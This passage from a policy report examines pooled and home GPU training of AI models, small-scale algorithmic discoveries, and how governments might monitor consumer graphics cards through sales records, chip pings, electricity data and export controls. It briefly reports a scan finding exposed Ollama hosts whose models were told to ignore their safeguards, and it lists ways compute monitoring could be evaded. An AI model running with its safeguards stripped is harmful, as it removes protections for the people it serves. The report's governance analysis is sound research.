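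The three biggest runs relied on data-centre hardware. The American company Prime Intellect let people contribute to training INTELLECT-1 only by renting H100s through its platform, according to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* The company's later model, INTELLECT-3, used a centralised set-up, Sevilla notes.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents the company's Psyche network as a way to use "underutilized hardware", but the company approved who could join the training run for its Consilience model. Lidin and colleagues tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. It scored 24.2%, no better than guessing.

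Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these runs. Templar, a project that pays participants in cryptocurrency, let anyone with the right hardware join. To catch cheating, it checked whether each participant's changes improved the model, and whether they helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. In an average round, about 24 participants submitted changes, and Templar used those of about 17. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly more than Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on almost twice as much text. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, nearly three years earlier.

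Lidin and colleagues report that each 20-minute round of training needed a pause of only 70 seconds for communication, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. This is hard to reconcile with their compression figures, which imply that each participant's changes should come to about 2 GB. Everyone has to download everyone else's changes, so with 20 participants each would download 37 GB, which would take about ten minutes at that speed. The real connections may have been faster, or some of the transfer may have happened during training. Either way, the amount each participant has to download grows with the number of participants, so thousands of homes would need a different way to combine their changes.

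BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a planned successor. If every participant had to hold a full copy of the model, each would need 16,000 GB of memory, or about 83 B200s.

### How much the home cards did

Only the Pluralis runs used many consumer GPUs, and they did far less computing than the others. Pluralis counted over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs in Node0-7.5B, but a single gaming card could do the run's 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP in about five months if the model fitted in its memory. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* calls the latest run, Pluralis-13B, a test of the system.

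Pluralis-8B is the best evidence so far that consumer GPUs can train a fairly large model together. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the model learned almost as well as a comparison model that Pluralis trained conventionally. For the same theoretical computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a server with H100s.

The size of the network was modest, though. It handled about 170,000 tokens a second, at 4.2 tokens for every trillion FLOP of theoretical capacity:

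170,000 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 40,000 trillion FLOP a second, or about 41 H100s.

That equals about 120 gaming cards. It would still count as a covered cluster under MIRI's draft agreement.

Much of this capacity also belonged to Pluralis. Early in the run, its dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%, roughly the power of seven gaming cards. The network later grew by over 40%, which would have raised the contributors' share to about a third if they supplied all the growth. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run depended on the company's machines, which did all the averaging because contributors' connections were less reliable.

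### Home machines in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits home machines better than training from scratch does. A model that has already been trained attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so a home machine doesn't need the extra memory that training requires, and it only has to send back text.

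Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which Macs generate the attempts and a data-centre GPU adjusts the weights. Generation often takes more than 90% of the time in this kind of training. In 2025 Prime Intellect divided the work similarly for INTELLECT-2, which improved a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Sevilla writes that more than 800 machines took part and generation used four times as much computing as training.

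The machines need new weights from time to time. Downloading the 64 GB of weights in a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 17 minutes at 500 megabits a second. This delay is manageable because the method still works when the attempts come from a version of the model that is two to five updates old.

Home machines could do a significant share of the work of improving an open-weight model. A frontier company is unlikely to use them, because it would have to send its unreleased weights to strangers. Volunteers would still depend on a company to train the original model.

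### How far pooled training could grow

Sevilla found that the largest pooled training runs used 600,000 times more computation in 2025 than in 2020, growing about twentyfold a year. The computation used in frontier training grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Sevilla doubts that the networks can attract enough chips to sustain that growth.

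Two existing networks suggest how large networks of home computers might become. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second at its peak. In 100 days, a network that fast could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would buy an AI data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

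From these examples, Sevilla estimates that pooled networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. With longer training runs as well, they could train models with 50 to 5,000 times more computation than they had used by late 2025. Sevilla thinks it is technically feasible to train frontier models this way, but that pooled networks are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

The upper end of that range comes from Bitcoin, which is a poor guide to home computing because it runs mostly on specialised machines in industrial buildings, and those machines can't train AI. Folding@home is a better comparison. Matching its peak would take about 18,000 gaming cards at the speed assumed throughout this report.

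A frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 440,000 cards if they lost no efficiency, or 2.6 million if they lost as much efficiency as Sevilla estimates for 10,000 machines. The higher figure is at least a tenth of the 20 to 25 million PCs with Nvidia gaming cards that Dunnmon and colleagues counted. Someone would also have to pay for the electricity, which could be up to 1,400 kilowatt-hours per card.

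Growth also seems to have slowed since Sevilla wrote in December 2025. The largest runs at the time used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so another twentyfold increase would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by now. Covenant-72B, apparently the largest completed run, used about 4% of that.

Pooled training could still limit what regulators can achieve. Sevilla points out that if enforcement relies on finding large data centres, it will miss models small enough for a pooled network to train. Covenant-72B already exceeds the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that this kind of training could undermine key assumptions of compute governance, but says that export controls remain relevant. That should hold as long as the biggest pooled runs depend on data-centre chips. A secret network would have the same memory, bandwidth and efficiency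 problems, and would also have to recruit members without attracting attention.

### Discoveries that needed few chips

Someone who invents a better training method doesn't have to train a frontier model with it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much computing such inventions have taken by listing 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adding up the computation in the experiments that each original paper reported.

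The table gives six examples. The last column converts Barnett's figures into time on one gaming card, without accounting for whether the experiments would fit in the card's memory.

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 20 hours |
| AdamW | decides how to adjust each weight | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.6 days |
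| Transformer | the basic design of nearly all language models | 4 × 10^19 | 4 days |
| RMSNorm | keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 12 days |
| FlashAttention | makes better use of a chip's fast memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 8 weeks |
| ZeRO | divides training memory among many chips | negligible | needs about 150 cards at once |

A single modern gaming card could run the Google researchers' Transformer experiments in under a week. The research on ZeRO needed little computation but many chips, because ZeRO is a method for coordinating chips.

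Barnett then estimated that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. Limiting each project to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have had a similar effect. The largest home set-ups, with about 24 gaming cards, are roughly fast enough for the work behind the other half.

These figures cover only published experiments and leave out failed attempts, earlier work that an idea built on, and later tests on larger models. Barnett also had to leave out innovations that companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips had no reason to economise, and Barnett expects they would have managed with fewer under a cap.

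The advantage of small experiments may be shrinking. Barnett found that, excluding innovations that needed negligible computation, the computation used to develop an innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware speed was growing about 2.1-fold. If these trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, far more than any home has.

The catalogue also shows only what was possible on small hardware, and most of the people who made these discoveries worked for companies or universities. Barnett concludes that limits on chips need support from other measures, such as laws.

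### Improvements that appear only at scale

A method that helps a small model may do little for a large one, or the reverse. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured algorithmic progress came from a few changes whose benefits grow with scale.

Researchers tested an earlier estimate that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computation each one saved. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Including published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than 100 times.

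They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design that it replaced, at different sizes. To reach a fairly easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the amount of computation in a large 2023 training run, they estimated the following gains:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early version of the Transformer
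- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text
- 2.6-fold from all the other improvements they included.

Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 3,400. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. By that measure, the two gains that depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

Their own experiments were very small, however. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so the comparison with 2023 training runs extrapolates the trend across several orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would change the 352-fold figure a lot. They also didn't test improvements in training data or anything introduced after 2023, including modern reinforcement learning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a similar pattern, in which the Transformer was followed by perhaps another tenfold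 gain from improvements to the core learning method, but it relies heavily on the same study.

Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, small experiments can still lead to important discoveries. The Transformer is their main example of a method that works best at scale, but according to Barnett's catalogue, it took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop. Its advantage was already large with that much compute and grew as compute increased.

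Ideas that show no benefit in a small test are the greater difficulty. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which weren't short of memory, so its value became clear only later. By contrast, layer normalisation, an earlier relative of RMSNorm, helped at every size.

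Small experiments can also give the wrong answer. In 2020 OpenAI researchers estimated how best to divide computation between a bigger model and more training text. Their advice favoured model size too heavily, partly because their test models were too small. Researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with larger experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if a method's benefit changes with scale, researchers have to test it at many sizes to learn how much it helps.

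A home user can test an idea on small models of several sizes and extrapolate the trend to larger ones, but somebody with a data centre must still check that the trend holds. The data centre's owner then gains most from the discovery.

### Muon, from speed contests to a trillion parameters

The Muon optimizer is a recent example of a small discovery that large companies adopted. An optimizer is the rule that turns each training step's results into changes to the model's weights. AdamW, the usual choice, sets the size of the change separately for every weight, while Muon adjusts the changes to a whole table of weights together. The proposed change to a table usually has a few strong patterns and many weak ones, and Muon makes them all about equally strong. This helps the model learn from the weak patterns, which would otherwise have little effect.

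Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and others developed Muon in late 2024 through contests to train small models as fast as possible. In one contest, Muon reduced the time to train an image classifier on a single A100 from 3.3 seconds to 2.6. In another, contestants use eight H100s to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of performance, and Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. One gaming card could do the same run in about ten hours, but the contestants used data-centre chips.

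Moonshot then tried Muon on a much larger scale. In February 2025 its researchers reported that they had to add a rule to stop the weights from growing too large and adjust the size of the updates for tables of different shapes. With these changes, Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. That July, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model it had trained with Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot had to make another fix during development because some of the model's internal scores grew out of control.

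Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly 600,000 times as much as Jordan's record run. Muon's benefits in a small experiment therefore carried over to almost the largest scale, but Moonshot had to solve problems that hadn't appeared in small runs. Researchers also disagree about how much Muon saves. A Stanford team found in 2025 that Muon's advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold as models grew from about 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

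### nanochat and automated experiments on one GPU

Jordan's language-model contest grew out of a program written by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that train a small chatbot from scratch. Training the basic version takes about four hours on eight rented H100s and costs around $100. One gaming card would need about four days, and its memory could hold the model, which has about 560 million parameters.

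Nanochat produces a weak chatbot that makes many mistakes, so it doesn't make frontier training at home any more feasible. But it makes research cheaper, because anyone can change one part of the process and measure the effect within hours.

In March 2026 Karpathy automated that work with a program called autoresearch. An AI agent edits the training code and trains a small model for five minutes on one GPU. The agent keeps the change if the model improves, discards it if not, and then tries another. The program can run about 100 experiments overnight.

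Karpathy left a version of this running for about two days. It tried around 700 changes to nanochat and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also helped a model with twice as many layers. Together, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on eight H100s.

That is useful progress for two days without human work, but it came from tuning a small, fairly new program. A company that has spent years improving its training code would probably find fewer easy gains. Doubling the number of layers is a much smaller jump than going from a speed-contest model to Kimi K2. Large companies can also run the same kind of search on thousands of chips, then test the best ideas at full size.

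Home research also depends on how capable the agent is. Karpathy's experiments relied on a hosted frontier model to suggest changes. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card are about a year behind the frontier, so a home user may soon be able to run both the agent and the experiments without any outside service.

Hobbyists have already adapted autoresearch for Macs and gaming cards, but Karpathy developed it on an H100. At five minutes each, 700 experiments take 58 hours on that chip, or about a week on a gaming card. Renting an H100 for those 58 hours would cost less than $200, so taking away people's gaming cards would do little to stop this kind of research.

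## Whether home computing can be monitored

Any rule on home computing, from a register of graphics cards to a ban on certain training runs, depends on officials finding the machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three jobs: controlling chips that inspectors already know about, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the permitted amount of computing shrinks. Their analysis covers only data-centre chips. Gaming cards are harder to find because shops have sold millions of them without requiring buyers to give a reason.

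### How many cards there are

Nobody publishes a count of the gaming cards that can run useful AI models, but a rough estimate is possible. Manufacturers have shipped something like 40 million desktop graphics cards a year in the 2020s, or 200 million in five years. Suppose a quarter of them have at least 12 GB of memory, enough for a model of about 19 billion parameters at 4 bits, and 3% are at least as fast as Nvidia's RTX 4090:

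200 million × 0.25 = 50 million capable cards

200 million × 0.03 = 6 million top cards, or about 2 million H100-equivalents.

Both shares are guesses. Some of these cards have broken, which lowers the total, while laptops and shared-memory desktops would raise it. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Together, the top gaming cards may have about a tenth of the frontier chips' computing power, but it is spread among millions of owners.

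### Sale and resale

Shops are the easiest place to record who has a powerful card. Micro Center, an American retailer, now asks RTX 5090 buyers for identification and a promise to keep the card in the United States, according to Morales's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (2026). *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, describes a copy of the form that a customer in California posted online. Buyers give their legal name, address, phone number and email. If somebody else will use the card, the buyer must also name that person and say where the card will go and what it is for. The form follows federal guidance on preventing smuggling but does not appear to be a legal requirement, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026).

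The form records who bought a card but not the card's serial number, so if customs officers found a smuggled RTX 5090, they couldn't use the form to look up who had bought it. Adding the serial number would fix that, but the record would still identify only the first buyer, who can sell the card online or give it to a friend. Most of the cards already in people's homes have no such record.

The retailer holds the data, and investigators can ask for it. The main privacy risk is that burglars could use a leaked list of names and home addresses to find cards worth at least $5,000 each.

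### Signals from the chip

A chip could also report its own location. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most about this far away:

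200 × *t* ÷ 2 km.

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of that server. Using servers in several cities can narrow the area, but each millisecond of delay in a home connection adds 100 km of uncertainty. The method can show that a chip is probably in the United States rather than China. It can't identify a particular house, although the internet address the reply came from might.

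*Tracking AI Chips*, a September report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that such a system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators useful leads. It also warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that an independent body run the servers and that inspectors visit sites to follow up leads.

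Missed checks would be much harder to follow up in homes than in data centres. A data-centre chip runs almost constantly, but a gaming card can't respond when its owner switches off the PC or disconnects it from the internet. If 1% of the 6 million top cards missed a monthly check, inspectors would have 60,000 cases to investigate each month, nearly all with an innocent explanation.

A location check also doesn't show what a chip is doing. That would require a meter on the chip that counts its operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each made of fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has built a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough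 chips had the feature. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a dishonest owner could tamper with them.

A meter that counted AI operations on a gaming card would also count those from games, many of which use the card's AI circuits to sharpen their images. Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of harm, since a hobbyist's fine-tuning job can take more computation than a disinformation campaign.

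Signals from chips create security risks too. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who found a flaw in the location system might learn where chips are, or even disable them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the American bill, responds that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch. That addresses deliberate off switches, but the location system could still have accidental flaws.

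### Electricity and heat

Electricity companies already measure how much power each home uses, and smart meters often do so every 15 or 30 minutes. The table compares AI machines with ordinary household loads. The average American home uses about 29 kWh a day.

| Load | Power | Energy if it ran all day |
|---|---|---|
| PC with one RTX 5090, working hard | about 0.8 kW | 19 kWh |
| Portable heater | 1.5 kW | 36 kWh |
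| Home car charger | 7.2 kW | 173 kWh |
| 24 gaming cards at 450 watts each | 10.8 kW | 259 kWh |
| 48 gaming cards at 450 watts each | 21.6 kW | 518 kWh |

A PC with one graphics card uses about half as much power as a space heater, so nobody could identify it from an electricity bill. Forty-eight cards, about the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would use 18 times as much electricity as an average home, before counting cooling and the computers that hold the cards. At 17 cents per kWh, that would cost about $2,600 a month. Many older American homes have a 100-amp supply, which can safely provide about 19 kW continuously. That is too little for 48 cards, so their owners would need to upgrade the supply.

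Someone with that many cards could still avoid attention. Limiting each card to 300 watts would reduce the total to 14.4 kW, and solar panels would hide part of that. Without that limit, three friends who took 16 cards each would draw 7.2 kW per home, the same as a car charger, although a car doesn't charge all day.

A high power reading also doesn't show what caused it. Cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners use a lot of power for long periods too, and Ansari notes that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. No published study gives the rate of false alarms. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so if a search wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would go to 130,000 homes.

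Satellite monitoring works only for sites much larger than a home setup. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) by their distinctive cooling equipment. An automated classifier they cite found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on ordinary commercial buildings. Forty-eight gaming cards have about a sixth of that site's computing power.

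### Network traffic

A model that runs or trains on a single machine doesn't need the internet, so network monitoring can't detect most AI computing at home. The internet provider can see the initial download, but encryption hides its contents, and the size of a 16 GB model wouldn't stand out because many video games are larger.

Pooled training is easier to detect because the machines have to exchange data. The amount depends on the method. In the earlier example of a 10-billion-parameter model, each machine uploaded its changes after every five hours of training. That is about 96 GB a day without compression, which is a lot for a home, but only about 1.3 GB with compression, roughly as much as a couple of hours of video calls. Splitting a model across many homes requires sending much more data. A home that sent 100 megabits a second all day would upload over 1,000 GB.

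To search internet providers' records for pooled training, a state would have to require providers to keep data on everyone's connections. Participants could still use a virtual private network (VPN) to hide which computers they were connecting to.

### The scan of exposed Ollama machines

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes the largest public attempt to find privately run models. The security company's researchers worked with Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that were running Ollama and would answer requests from strangers. About 23,000 of these machines appeared regularly and accounted for most of the 7.23 million observations. More than a third appeared only once.

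It isn't clear how many of the hosts were in homes. When the researchers sorted them by type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When they used broader categories, only 32% came under "telecom/residential", the same share as the largest cloud companies. That gives a range of 56,000 to 98,000 hosts, some of which would be in offices. The scan may also have counted some machines more than once, because home internet addresses change from time to time. Between 16% and 19% of hosts had no clear classification, depending on the method.

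The hosts mostly ran a few well-known models. Meta's Llama family was the most common, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, and 72% of the model versions the researchers saw were compressed to 4 bits. Nearly half of the hosts could use tools, for example to run code or contact other software. At least 201 hosts gave the model instructions to ignore its safeguards, and the true number could be higher because the researchers could see only some of the instructions.

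Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes a setting, and most home routers block incoming connections unless the owner allows them. The scan therefore found only machines whose owners had opened them to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. Ollama's reported user numbers for the first half of 2026 were 25 to 50 times higher than the number of hosts in the scan, though the figures cover different periods and count different things.

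A state could repeat such a scan cheaply and without help from any company. The results would be useful for warning owners, because strangers can use an exposed machine to write spam at the owner's expense, or possibly reach private files through its tools. The scan is a poor way to find dangerous users, since anyone who wants to hide can leave Ollama's default setting unchanged. SentinelLABS adds that even when a scan finds a home machine, there is often no company with the authority to shut it down.

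### Model downloads and rented chips

Websites that share models can record which account or internet address downloaded a file, and when. These records would show who was interested in a model, but not whether they ran it or what they did with it. They would also miss anyone who got a copy from a friend or a site abroad. The records would be huge, since a single popular model can have millions of downloads a month. They would also be sensitive, because a list of someone's models, like a list of their library books, might suggest a medical problem or a taste for erotic fiction.

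Ansari writes that companies that rent out chips already record, for billing and maintenance, which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work took. Governments could use these records now. They could also require the companies to check customers' identities, though a customer could split a job among several providers. These measures could reveal a hobbyist who fine-tunes on a rented H100, but they don't cover hardware that people own, such as a gaming card.

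Software can also guess from such records whether a customer is training an AI model. Ansari cites tests in which it was right 95% of the time, under conditions where nobody was trying to fool it. That is less useful than it sounds when forbidden jobs are rare. Suppose a company handles a million jobs, 100 of them are forbidden, and a similar classifier makes errors 5% of the time in both directions:

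100 × 0.95 = 95 correct alarms

999,900 × 0.05 ≈ 50,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 500 would be right, so investigators would have to look through many innocent customers' work.

Some marketplaces, such as Vast.ai, let people rent out their own gaming graphics cards. The marketplace records what hardware each owner offers, when it is in use and where to send the money. Owners who never rent out their cards don't appear in these records. For now, governments are more interested in large customers. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026) describes a November rule against Chinese companies renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad that they can't legally buy.

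### What export controls show

Export controls provide the best real test of policing gaming cards. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and since November 2023 the restrictions have included the RTX 4090, as the hardware journalist Walton described. The rules use a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For the RTX 4090, Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* gives:

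660.8 × 8 ≈ 5,286.

The limit was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia responded with a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D. Tom's Hardware lists it as 11% slower in general computing, and if its TPP were reduced by the same proportion, it would be about 4,700. Nvidia could therefore comply with a limit based on specifications by selling a card that was almost as good.

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, studied what would happen if Chinese organisations tried to stockpile gaming cards until 2035. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* considers three scenarios:

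- In the baseline scenario, a stockpiler imports cards legally but avoids buying so many that the United States tightens its rules.
- With massive investment, the stockpiler buys as many as possible and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible because American officials would react.
- With improved enforcement, the stockpiler can buy fewer cards legally and has to smuggle the rest.

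IAPS estimated that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or millions of cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could reduce the number by "half an order of magnitude", or a factor of about three. That reduction would seriously hinder somebody building a supercomputer, but a person who wanted one card could still get it.

IAPS calculated that gaming cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-centre chips, and that a Chinese stockpile of them could be used to reproduce GPT-4 quickly. It didn't expect the cards to keep China level with the frontier, because it estimated that data-centre chips would be about three times faster at training large models in 2025 and five times faster by 2035. It also estimated that the stockpile would probably have a fifth or less of the computing power of China's own AI chips. There was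 already evidence that Chinese workshops were adding memory to gaming cards and adapting them for data centres.

Exporters could apply for a special exception to the restriction on gaming cards, which news reports often describe as a ban. IAPS explains that the exception was available because the cards are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers", and that it gave Chinese buyers partial access through legal channels. IAPS recommended keeping this distinction based on design and marketing for now, since chip designers could easily get round any purely technical definition. It wanted officials to refuse exceptions for future gaming cards that were well suited to large AI jobs, and to require exporters to check their customers.

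The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs the controls, has since loosened the rules for some chips. In a January rule, BIS (2026) agreed to consider exports to China case by case for certain commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. An RTX 5090 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 6,700 and memory bandwidth of about 1,800 GB a second. Exporters still need permission, and the October form shows that American retailers still worry about smuggling.

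These export controls apply at the border and focus on a few large exporters, and they can succeed by reducing the total exported. A rule on home computing would be harder to enforce because it would have to track individual graphics cards inside a country where people can buy and sell them freely.

### Whether chip-location laws would cover gaming cards

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The original Senate text on GovInfo defines the covered chips by their export-control categories. PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high end GPUs* noted that these categories include the RTX 4090.

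A later version of the measure would leave out gaming cards. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would add the measure to the annual defence bill but exempt chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. It also excludes chips inside the United States, so it would not affect an American hobbyist, even one with second-hand data-centre chips.

Hobbyists abroad might be more likely to be affected, because the amendment covers chips that change hands within a foreign country as well as exports. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 limit, so a German who bought a used one from a neighbour could be affected if the final rules followed the text literally. The older V100 has a TPP of about 2,000, well below the limit. Officials could avoid covering such purchases by exempting small resales, and the amendment lets them vary the requirements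 by region and type of buyer.

In March, the semiconductor industry's trade association called the Chip Security Act's location requirements potentially infeasible. But in November Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the measure that month and expected to publish the final defence bill in December, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman also objects that the measure asks for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, giving smugglers time to move their chips.

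### Legal limits on watching homes

American courts give homes more protection than almost any other place. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search and normally required a warrant, even though the agents never entered the house. The same reasoning would apply to the heat from a room full of graphics cards. However, the Court limited its rule to technology that is not "in general public use", and anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

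The law on smart meters is less clear. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when it recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people were doing indoors. The court allowed the programme because the city was managing its electricity supply and not looking for crimes, but warned that it might rule differently if police had easy access to the data.

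For more than a decade, Sacramento's electricity utility searched customers' records for high use and gave police lists of homes that might be growing cannabis. It passed on more than 33,000 tips, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that helped to challenge the programme. In November 2025 a California judge ruled that the programme broke a state law on the privacy of electricity data. A search for home AI machines would use the same records and would likewise put innocent households under suspicion.

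Information that people give to businesses has weaker constitutional protection than what they keep at home. Investigators can often get sales records with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain than a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that investigators generally need a warrant for a week or more of location data from a mobile phone, because it reveals so much about a person's life. A court might extend that reasoning to a detailed log of how someone uses a computer, but probably not to a receipt for a graphics card.

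The law also limits physical inspection. Since *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), even a housing inspector has needed a warrant to enter a home if the occupant refuses. Such a warrant is easier to get than a criminal search warrant, but officials still couldn't simply inspect every home where a graphics card had stopped responding to remote checks.

European law protects the home through Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires any interference to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. In 2009 the Dutch Senate blocked a plan for compulsory smart meters after legal researchers found that detailed readings could breach Article 8, and the Netherlands later let households refuse the meters. The EU's highest court has repeatedly struck down laws that made telecom companies keep data on everyone's communications to fight ordinary crime. In 2024 it allowed France, under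 strict conditions, to use stored internet addresses to identify people who shared copyrighted files. A European state could therefore probably investigate a particular suspicious download, but would have trouble justifying collecting everyone's traffic to look for pooled training.

### Light and heavy measures

The lightest useful measure would be to keep sales records only for bulk buyers. If every seller had to report anyone who bought ten or more top gaming cards in a year, and officials combined the reports, someone who wanted more cards could avoid being reported by recruiting other people to buy nine each. The table shows how many buyers that would take.

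| Purpose | Cards | Buyers needed to avoid a report |
|---|---|---|
| One home machine | 1 | 1 |
| Reaching MIRI's proposed limit | 48 | 6 |
| Matching 1,000 H100s | 3,000 | 334 |
| A frontier training run in 100 days, with no loss of efficiency | 440,000 | about 49,000 |

Six friends could easily keep a scheme secret, but one with hundreds of buyers would probably attract attention. Records of purchases of ten or more cards would include almost no hobbyists, because ten cards cost at least $50,000. The records would miss second-hand sales, but buying 3,000 used cards one at a time would be slow and conspicuous.

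Governments could instead check only a sample of sales, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. If a distributor sold 5% of its cards to a stockpiler, an inspector who checked 100 random sales would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the stockpiler's purchases (1 − 0.95^100). If the share were only 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%. Spot checks can therefore detect the same large purchases as bulk records, and they involve far fewer customers.

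A licence for every owner would go much further. Dunnmon and colleagues' estimate of 20 to 25 million American PCs with Nvidia gaming cards gives an idea of the cost. If each licence took half an hour of an official's time, and an official worked 1,800 hours a year and cost $100,000, then:

22.5 million × 0.5 ÷ 1,800 = 6,250 officials, or $625 million.

That is nearly three times the $223 million that BIS requested for its entire budget in 2025, even before renewals and enforcement. Licensing only the top cards would cost much less, but it would miss cheaper cards that can run most of the same small models.

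Tracking every card would require owners to report each sale, and inspectors to investigate those who didn't. New cards could carry a location mechanism, but it would be hard to add one to the roughly 50 million capable cards already in use. Montana would also have to justify any such system under its right-to-compute law.

Licences and tracking would have some value against small users, who don't appear in bulk records. Police who found an unlicensed machine while investigating a fraud could bring an extra charge, and they might use its serial number to trace an accomplice. But they would first have to find the machine by some other means, and the scheme would require millions of gamers to register their cards for this limited benefit.
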